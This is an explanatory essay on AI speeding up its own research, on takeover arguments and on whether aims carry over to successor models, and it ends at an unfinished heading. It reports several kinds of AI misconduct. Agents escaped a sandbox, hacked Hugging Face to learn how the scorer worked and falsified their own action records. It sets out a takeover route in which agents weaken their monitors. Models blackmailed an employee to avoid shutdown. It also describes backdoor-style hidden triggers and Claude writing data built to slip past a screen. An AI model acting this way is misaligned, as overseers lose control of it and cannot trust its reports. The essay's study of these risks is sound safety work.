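Outside AI companies, people have seen large increases in activity lead to small increases in output. *Where is the acceleration of science? (2026)* discusses research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who tracked AI's effect through successive stages of software production. AI increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold, but increased the number of finished releases far less. According to the post, economists were also not publishing many more papers.

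AI companies may do better than that. They have more capable models than the public does and use them much more heavily, and they can test an improvement to a training program faster than a software company can find customers for a new product. But the same thing could happen to them on a smaller scale, with much more code and many more experiments producing only slightly better models.

METR guessed in its July note that researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast for AI progress to double in speed, because progress depends on computing power as well as labour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed about 5 times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the speed would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, which would be about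 40 times if the staff poll was right. Redwood Research was very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate.

We can turn these guesses into a rough calculation by assuming that progress is proportional to labour raised to some fixed power. For example, if a 3.5-fold gain in labour doubles progress, the power is ln 2 / ln 3.5, or about 0.55, and a fourfold gain multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.2. The table shows this calculation for each guess.

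| Source of the guess | Gain in labour that doubles progress | Progress if labour gains fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 1.3 times |

The sources define a gain in labour slightly differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, people who accept the staff poll could disagree about whether AI had sped up progress by 30% or had more than doubled its pace.

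### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The alternative is to measure directly whether progress has sped up. METR tried to do this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led several forecasters to shorten their timelines. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Claude for the work.

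The 1.9-fold estimate compares the pace of progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, as measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

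The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise the same pace as before. He thinks that interpretation no longer fits the data once internal models are included. Outsiders who rely on the public record might therefore see nothing unusual for months.

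METR's measurement is stronger evidence that progress has sped up than it is of the cause. METR guesses that AI explains most of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, when the later period begins. Anthropic can't compare its progress with that of an otherwise identical company that doesn't use AI. The benchmarks also contain mostly tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for AI companies to train for.

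As METR observed in July, an acceleration in capabilities is a lagging measure, visible only after a model has the new capabilities. By then, researchers may already be using that model to build the next one. Counts of agents and code are worse measures of progress, but they are available sooner.

### The pretraining record

A different measure is a model's loss in pretraining. To predict text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. If p is always 1/8, the loss is ln 8, or about 2.08. Researchers often express this as perplexity, which here is 8 because the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

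In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. In a note on that record, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

This is surprising because loss normally falls more and more slowly. Developers can reduce only part of it, because text is never perfectly predictable. If the reducible part is 0.50 and every tenfold increase in training compute removes a fifth of what remains, the first increase lowers the loss by 0.10, the second by 0.08 and the third by 0.064. With steady growth in compute, the curve should flatten, but OpenAI's became much steeper.

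AI help is one possible explanation, with some support from the researchers who credited Codex with insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. But the recent period covers less than a year, so one or two big discoveries could account for the whole change, whoever made them. A sudden increase in training compute could also contribute. So could training data that more closely resembles OpenAI's code, which would lower the loss on that code without making the model much better at anything else.

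The sevenfold figure doesn't mean that research is going seven times as fast. Loss and the Epoch index use different scales, and the same fall in loss may improve ability more at some levels than at others. Loss also leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) treats this as an important feature of the measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time.

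According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute it uses. He concludes that in recent years better algorithms have improved model capabilities more than extra training compute has.

That makes it less likely that bigger training runs explain Anthropic's acceleration. It doesn't rule out computing power as a cause, because companies also need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute also complicates OpenAI's count of experiments. In August 2026 the number per researcher who ran experiments was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown a lot. If a company gets more agents and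 more chips in the same year, you can't tell from its totals which made the difference.

### Who checks the figures

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in the answer. It isn't obvious whether that interest leads them to overstate or understate how much of their research AI does. A company may want investors to think its research is advancing quickly, and regulators to think that everything is under control.

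In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions may have been honest, but the public wording would probably have led readers to imagine a smaller number.

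The difference matters because companies attach safety commitments to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR could see this because Anthropic gave it unusual access. The public can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic withheld the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement but falls well short of open data. The evaluation also covers only one company. Toner and colleagues had already warned that the existing evidence was insufficient and depended on what companies chose to release.

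Both companies say they want more disclosure. OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to publicly track their progress towards RSI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure quite different things, but developers could be compared if the others reported the same figures as Anthropic, with the same definitions.

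AISI is concerned about both how fast AI research moves and how much of it AI systems do. Faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. The more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next, whatever the speed. On that view, governments need to know how quickly capabilities are growing compared with how long the safety work takes, and how much of each new model its predecessor built. A company could double its pace by hiring people and buying chips, or it could hand nearly all of the work to AI and keep the same pace. An index of model capabilities alone would not show the second change.

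## Why might fast self-improvement end in human extinction?

The more of AI research people hand over to AI systems, the more depends on what those systems aim at. Some researchers think that an AI with the wrong aims could kill everyone once it became capable enough, and that fast self-improvement would leave people little chance to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case for general readers in a book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue roughly as follows:

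Step 1: Developers build an AI with aims they did not intend.

Second, whatever its aims are, the AI can almost always serve them better if it has more resources and nobody can shut it down.

Step 3: The AI becomes able to overpower the people who oppose it.

Step 4: People do not correct the problem in time.

The conclusion is that the AI takes control and uses the world for its own ends. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people then "tend to die as a side effect".

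An aim here means an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably tends towards. A chess program aims at checkmate in this sense, whether or not it has any inner life.

A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. More evidence on all three has appeared since the book came out, but it settles none of them.

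### Aims nobody intended

Developers can set a model's aims only indirectly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Instrumental Convergence*, on their book's companion site If Anyone Builds It, that current methods could therefore produce an enormous variety of final aims, which researchers would struggle to predict or shape. They describe the problem with such an AI as "not malice, but indifference".

Recent evidence about AI systems' aims comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards lowered. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw, and was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face,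 a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI, but OpenAI's customers lost no data or service.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research then investigated what the agents had been trying to do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the forbidden channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. Their efforts gained them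 nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

People disagree about what this means. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes it as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. In July the AI-risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the agents were misaligned but showed no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined. Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading still partly holds, because in the cases they saw the agents meant to fool the automated scorer and not people, but a human reviewer would have relied on the same records.

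Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks this discussion misses the point. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. "Normal accident", in the title of Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), is a term for failures that are almost bound to happen in complicated, tightly connected systems.

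Khlaaf is probably right that better isolation would have stopped the break-in, but it wouldn't have changed what the agents tried to do when they got stuck. The incident is therefore good evidence that training can produce aims the developer did not intend, though much weaker evidence that those aims are lasting or ambitious, since the agents spent a few days trying to pass a test. The outside investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week.

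The main objection to this step of the argument is that alignment may be tractable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are so much more informative that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's findings give this some support because they point to specific faults in training. In some training tasks, agents that cheated received a high reward. In the test itself, the agents had no acceptable way to give up, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 93% of the tasks they discussed.

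A developer can fix faults like these, but checking that the fix has worked is harder. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model might learn not to cheat or to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Its test results would improve either way. Whether alignment is tractable depends largely on whether researchers can tell these outcomes apart.

### Why different aims lead to similar behaviour

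*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, also on If Anyone Builds It, distinguishes what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else. People manufacture plastic, for example, because it is useful. Drivers head to many destinations, but almost all need fuel at some point. Similarly, an AI could use energy, computing power and better technology for nearly any purpose, and it couldn't achieve much if people shut it down or rewrote it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that it would want to stop people from building a rival AI, and that it would prefer quick plans because they leave less time for something to go wrong.

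The July incident fits this fairly well. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and started to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that several agents that volunteered for risky experiments ended their own runs early. This is consistent with the theory, since survival is only a means to an end and the group could continue without them. Still, a misaligned AI won't necessarily fight to stay switched on.

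The argument also has a gap between seeking resources and seeking all of them. An AI whose only goal is to pass one test gains little from a second data centre and nothing from other stars. The argument requires open-ended aims, so that more resources always help. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to care about a great many strange things, including some it could never have enough of. This is a prediction about minds that nobody has built. It seems more plausible for an AI that runs a company for years, which developers are trying to build, than for one that answers questions.

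### From intelligence to power

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between people and a superintelligence to a chess game against a modern program, which even the best human players lose badly. They expect the AI to hide what it is doing until it has copies and supply chains that people cannot shut down.

The chess comparison favours the AI, because both sides in chess start with the same pieces and can see the whole board. An AI would start without factories or armies, and it would have to discover many facts by experiment. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Even if AI sped up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials would still take years. They also doubt that AI is as close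 to doing research by itself as its scores suggest. When they had frontier agents write papers on open-ended AI research questions, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

Two of them had made a longer case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy, and that in the meantime people and organisations would stay in control and a growing share of human work would be controlling AI.

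Their argument is strong for changes that need people's cooperation, such as approving a drug or reorganising a hospital. It is weaker for an AI that acts against people's wishes, which wouldn't ask for permission. But the AI would still need electricity, machines and materials, and intelligence can't produce those instantly.

Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July incident, describes a route that requires less physical power at the start. Misaligned agents keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, weaken the systems that monitor them and recruit newer models. The company keeps handing over work until the agents control its research. By then, governments and armies may also depend on the company's AI systems, which would allow the agents to seize power. In August 2026 she thought frontier agents could probably carry out the first stage within six months. She also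 felt the incident was more than halfway from the simple cheating of early 2026 to a full takeover.

Nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. The later stages would happen only if governments adopted the technology quickly, so the slow institutions that Kapoor and colleagues describe could protect people then. They would protect people less at the beginning of Cotra's route, because AI companies adopt AI faster than anyone else.

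Other AIs might also keep a dangerous one in check. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* discusses the idea that AIs could be cleverer than people but remain subordinate because they lack rights, wealth or power. Its author thinks this might work in a slow takeoff, but only with good institutions and probably with the help of other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a group of superintelligences could agree to divide the available resources among themselves, and would then have no reason to give newcomers a share.

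The July incident doesn't inspire much confidence in AIs as guards. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active in the group during the main attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. When one agent paused because it recognised that an action was unauthorised, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. But these agents came from one developer and had the same reason to cheat. Systems from competing companies, with different training and rewards for reporting each other, might behave differently. They could protect people only if some were aligned and none of the others was far ahead.

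### Losing control without dying out

If an AI did take control, humanity might be marginalised rather than wiped out. Chan and colleagues mention both as possible extreme results. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains why he expects extinction. An AI that used up the sun's energy would kill everyone without having to attack anyone. It could also harvest the energy in Earth's living things, and if it were completely indifferent to them, it would do so whenever harvesting yielded more energy than it used.

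Complete indifference to humans is a strong assumption. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that could use all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving that part to people. Even a slight concern for humans, perhaps picked up from human writing in its training data, might be enough for it to spare them. The AI would give up much more by sparing people while it was still confined to Earth, where they occupy the land, run the power stations and might build a competitor.

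Another objection is that killing every last person would be hard, as a scientist at the research organisation RAND argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A disease that killed 99.99% of people, for example, would leave more than 800,000 alive. This is a good reply to stories in which a single disaster caused by an AI kills everyone. It is weaker if the AI remains in control afterwards, because the survivors would depend on land, air and a climate that the AI might be changing for its own purposes.

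### What speed adds

Nothing in the argument so far requires a fast takeoff. Ord and Chan and colleagues give several reasons why speed would make things worse.

People would learn less from weaker systems. If a company releases a new model every six months and progress becomes ten times as fast, each model will be ahead of the last by what used to be five years of progress. Problems that would have appeared in the models in between might first appear in one that can do enormous harm. The July agents were skilled enough to break into another company, but not to cause a catastrophe. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

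Some defences would also fall behind. Chan and colleagues think AI could speed up attack and defence about equally in computer security, because both are mostly digital. In biology, AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture each dose of vaccine and give it to a patient. Laws would fall behind too. If a law takes eighteen months to pass, AI will make fifteen years' worth of progress in that time at the tenfold pace.

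Human understanding would probably suffer too. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice a fault and may lose the expertise to fix it. Even at the present pace, people can miss warnings. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise how significant this was. OpenAI uncovered the full activity only after an alert on 19 July. If progress were ten times faster, a delay of nearly eight weeks would cover about eighteen months of progress at today's pace.

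Finally, the gap in ability between the leading AI and its competitors would widen even if its lead in months stayed the same, making it harder for rival AIs to restrain the leader. This gap could be dangerous even without misaligned AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might threaten or attack it first to prevent this. Ord adds that a single misaligned AI might corrupt all later ones if its aims carried over to its successors.

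Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems could also accelerate safety research, and that people would have more time to respond if superhuman ability came first in a few narrow fields. Ord, however, expects self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it. This seems likely wherever safety depends on human decisions, because a faster AI doesn't make a board or a parliament decide faster.

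In a slow takeoff, training could still produce unintended aims, and resources would be useful for almost any of them. An AI could still become more powerful than its opponents, though it would be harder for one system to get far ahead. The largest difference would be that people had a better chance to correct mistakes. *Superintelligence FAQ* imagines AIs that reach average human intelligence in 2070 and Einstein's level in 2120. For those fifty years, some people would still be cleverer than the AIs and could test and reprogram them.

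But more time would help only if people used it. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) describes a slower path, called gradual disempowerment, which its author thinks could also end in extinction. Companies and governments hand over one task after another because the AI does it better, until people no longer have the skills or influence to take the work back. No AI has to defeat anyone for this to happen. A slow takeoff makes a sudden seizure of power less likely, but it does little to prevent gradual disempowerment.

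### How likely is it?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. Her own article quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his forecast as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shows how carelessly people repeat these numbers. The economist Tim Harford (2026) is just as sceptical, and suggests in *The problem with P(doom)* that people make up a number because it is easier than keeping track of all the complications.

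Surveys don't settle how likely extinction is. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, half of the AI researchers who answered gave a probability of 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers aren't estimates of extinction alone. In Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, the researchers who ran the survey warn that experts' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. The survey also predates the agents that now do much of the work at AI companies.

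Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. This shows that the worry has spread well beyond a few campaigners, but not how likely the researchers think extinction is, since someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably want to slow down.

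The estimates differ so much partly because the argument has several parts. Suppose someone assigns a probability to each of the four steps and to the conclusion, in each case assuming that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 3% if each is 50%, 33% if each is 80%, and 77% if each is 95%. Two people who disagree moderately about each part can therefore reach very different overall probabilities. This calculation also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which doesn't follow the same steps.

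The mathematician Timothy Gowers sees uncertainty about the risk as a reason for more people to study it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. Even a small reduction would therefore be worth a lot of effort. But the 0.1 is also a guess, and nobody yet knows how to measure whether a piece of safety research has achieved it.

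## Can an AI build its successor without its aims changing?

Ord's warning that a single misaligned AI might corrupt all later ones assumes that aims pass from one generation to the next. If they do, a well-aligned AI could also produce a line of well-aligned successors, and developers would only have to get alignment right once. If aims shift, even perfect alignment in the first AI does little to guarantee that later ones will be aligned. Theorists have debated this since the 2000s by reasoning about idealised agents, and since 2025 researchers have also had experiments on language models to draw on.

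### Wanting to keep a goal

The argument that an AI would try to keep its goals goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). A goal-seeking system judges every plan by its current goals, including any plan to change them. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. Suppose someone offers to rewrite it so that it will enjoy burning them. The agent would be content after the rewrite, but it refuses because it decides by its current goals and foresees a world with fewer books.

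Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to turn its goals into a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and to protect that function from change in almost all cases. But an AI short of memory might drop part of a very long utility function, and one that others can inspect might make itself value revenge to deter attackers.

This tendency would help a developer who had got the aims right and hinder one who had got them wrong, because a misaligned AI would resist correction. Some models already reason a little like Omohundro's agent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a fictional scenario, in which a model had the goal of serving American interests and learned that an employee who was having an affair planned to shut it down. Models that chose to blackmail the employee often reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from serving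 the goal. This is weak evidence of a general drive, since the test's instructions supplied the goal, and Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the situation for the start of a dramatic story. The argument also assumes that an AI has a settled goal to protect, and a language model that behaves differently with each prompt may not have one.

Even an AI with a settled goal could fail to pass it on to its successor, as many parents fail to pass their religion on to their children. An AI can copy its own parameters exactly, and the copy will have the same aims, but it will be no cleverer. To get a cleverer successor, the AI has to train a new network or change the old one, and then instil its aims through rewards and examples, as human developers do.

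### The Gödel machine

An AI could avoid this risk if it changed itself only after proving that the change was good. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such a program in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. According to *Gödel Machines*, the initial code contains axioms that describe the hardware, the utility function and the code itself, along with a search program that works through possible proofs. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the search program, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

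A rewrite counts as "useful" only if the machine can prove that making it now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search, which might find a better one later. Because the machine evaluates each rewrite with its old utility function, its aims can't drift by accident as long as the axioms are correct.

Nobody can produce such a proof for a large neural network. A proof needs an exact statement, and "the successor pursues what its developers intend" isn't exact. A developer could try to prove something narrower, for instance that the successor always gives the same answers as the present model. But a better model has to give some different answers, so the proof would have to distinguish improvements from changes of aim.

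Checking every case is infeasible too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible prompts of ten tokens. A proof that covered them all would need a precise account of how billions of parameters produce behaviour, which researchers don't have. It would also need axioms about the world the AI acts in, and if those were false, the proof wouldn't guarantee anything about how the AI would behave.

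Existing systems that rewrite themselves use tests instead of proofs. Many keep whichever version of a coding agent scores best on programming problems. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how much its later versions would improve, so they judged agents by their descendants' scores. Tests of an agent's conduct may likewise be a poor guide to how its descendants will behave.

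### The Löbian obstacle

An AI that could prove anything provable about its successor would still face a problem, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They say an agent "tiles" if it would approve a successor that makes decisions the same way it does.

Imagine a parent AI that is deciding whether to build a child AI. Both use the same proof system, T, which is a set of axioms and rules such as those of ordinary arithmetic. Both take an action only if T proves that it is safe. The parent's reasoning then goes like this:

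Step 1: Building the child is safe only if everything the child might do is safe, so the parent needs T to prove that.

An AI can't check its successor's actions one by one, because the successor will be smarter and will meet situations the AI hasn't thought of. The AI needs a general argument that its successor will keep the same aims.

Step 3: By reading the child's code, the parent can prove that the child acts only when T proves the action safe.

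Step 4: To conclude that the action really is safe, the parent needs T to prove that whatever T proves about safety is true.

Step 5: T can't prove this in general, so the parent can't approve the child.

Step 5 follows from a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. If T proves the statement "if T proves X, then X is true", then T also proves X. So T can prove that its proofs of X are reliable only when it can prove X anyway. If T could prove that its proofs of every statement are reliable, it could prove every statement, including that 0 = 1.

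Löb's theorem has a short proof. Gödel showed how to construct sentences that refer to themselves, so let S be the sentence "If T proves S, then X". Suppose T proves that if it proves X, then X is true. Now assume, within T, that T proves S. Then T also proves that it proves S, and combining this with S gives a proof of X. By the first supposition, X is true. T has therefore proved that if T proves S, then X. This is S itself, so T proves S. T also proves that it proves S, so it proves X.

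None of this makes the child dangerous. The child may be perfectly safe, and the parent still can't establish it by its own standard.

The parent can avoid the obstacle by giving its child a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. A parent with the fifth system in a series can approve a child with the fourth, which can approve a grandchild with the third. But the series runs out, and each generation can prove less than its parent, which is the opposite of self-improvement. Alternatively, the child could submit each proof to the parent, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but the parent would then have to stay in charge of every action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried a system in which each agent trusts its successors for some finite number of further steps but never learns the number. The successors can then keep the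 same system, but the guarantee is weaker.

A more practical reply is that real systems don't act on proofs. People trust calculators they have never verified, and developers accept language models based on test results. Löb's theorem doesn't stop an AI from building a successor that it considers 99.9% likely to be safe. This reply seems good for present AI, and it makes the Löbian obstacle unlikely to slow a takeoff. But only a valid proof would rule out error, so an AI that relies on probabilities takes some risk with every change. If it made a billion small changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its aims, it would have only a 37% chance of keeping those aims intact.

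### Traits that pass through unrelated data

How often aims change depends on how a successor gets them. One way is through training data, much of which AI systems now write or grade.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that data can carry traits that nobody can see in it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the experiment, as summarised in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In another version, a broadly misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through numbers.

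Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary prose can also pass a teacher model's preferences to its student. Their teachers paraphrased sentences, and a second model threw out any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The student of a teacher that loved dolphins was 19 points more likely to prefer dolphins than the student of a neutral teacher. The difference was still 18 points when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tested, though, and they used one small model throughout.

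A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling a model to love an animal mostly shifts its activations in one fixed direction. The shift slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including number sequences. A student trained to imitate those sequences picks up much the same shift, which then changes its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing, the student hardly picked up the preference.

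This also explains why the effect usually fails between different models, which represent the same idea in different directions. A successor from a new pretraining run would therefore probably not inherit hidden traits in this way. A successor could still inherit them if a company repeatedly improves one model in post-training, or if a student model starts with parameters taken from its teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) mentions that developers often start students from their teachers' parameters because it makes imitation work better.

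A love of owls is a very simple trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested some that are closer to what safety researchers worry about, again with training data that had nothing to do with the trait:

| Trait | Student before training | Teacher | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | 95.2% | 59.8% |
| Predicting the output of a small random network (share of variation explained) | almost no usable answers | 92% | 38% |
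| Trying to cheat at chess against a computer | 10.9% | 100% | 58.3% |

They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After learning from the teacher's number sequences, the student answered 23.5% of such prompts in French, and none of the prompts with a man's name. Hidden behavior like this is worrying because a test without the trigger would miss it.

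The effect may not matter much for frontier models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on, and not when they trained all of a model's parameters. Even with LoRA, the effect depended heavily on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same standing instructions used in training, but in only 13% when tested with none, compared with 9% before training. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for all their students. The original study found the effect in OpenAI's models using the company's own training service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's training method.

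Developers may also be able to weaken the effect. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on a training method that penalises the student for moving too far from its original predictions. Screening the data for suspicious content is less promising because these datasets contain none.

Screening can also fail against deliberate attempts to beat it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude to write training data that would pass a screen much like Anthropic's own and still misalign a small research model. After repeated attempts, Claude succeeded. It was following instructions and could practise against the screen, and the screen is only one of several defences. Still, a misaligned AI that helps produce its successor's training data might be able to do something similar.

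### Does alignment training carry over?

The successor needs to have good aims too. Developers can't train it for every situation it will face, so they need alignment training that carries over to new situations.

Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Their tests put a model in invented dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in such ways 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only reduced this to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much of this material.

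A very different dataset, in which users face ethical dilemmas and the AI only gives advice, did just as well with a twenty-eighth of the text. A model trained on it also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour. These results are encouraging because the training was so unlike the test that the model can hardly have just learned to pass it.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of the constitution training survived later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning trained the models to avoid harm, so it would be expected to help. A self-improving loop would involve a lot of reinforcement learning on coding and research, where some tasks accidentally reward cheating,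 as some of OpenAI's did before the July incident. Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on such tasks.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at the same company studies what happens inside models, gives a more recent and gloomier assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if a few methods generalise well and most don't. But Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why their methods work, so it is hard to know whether the same methods will work on a much more capable successor.

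### Fifty generations

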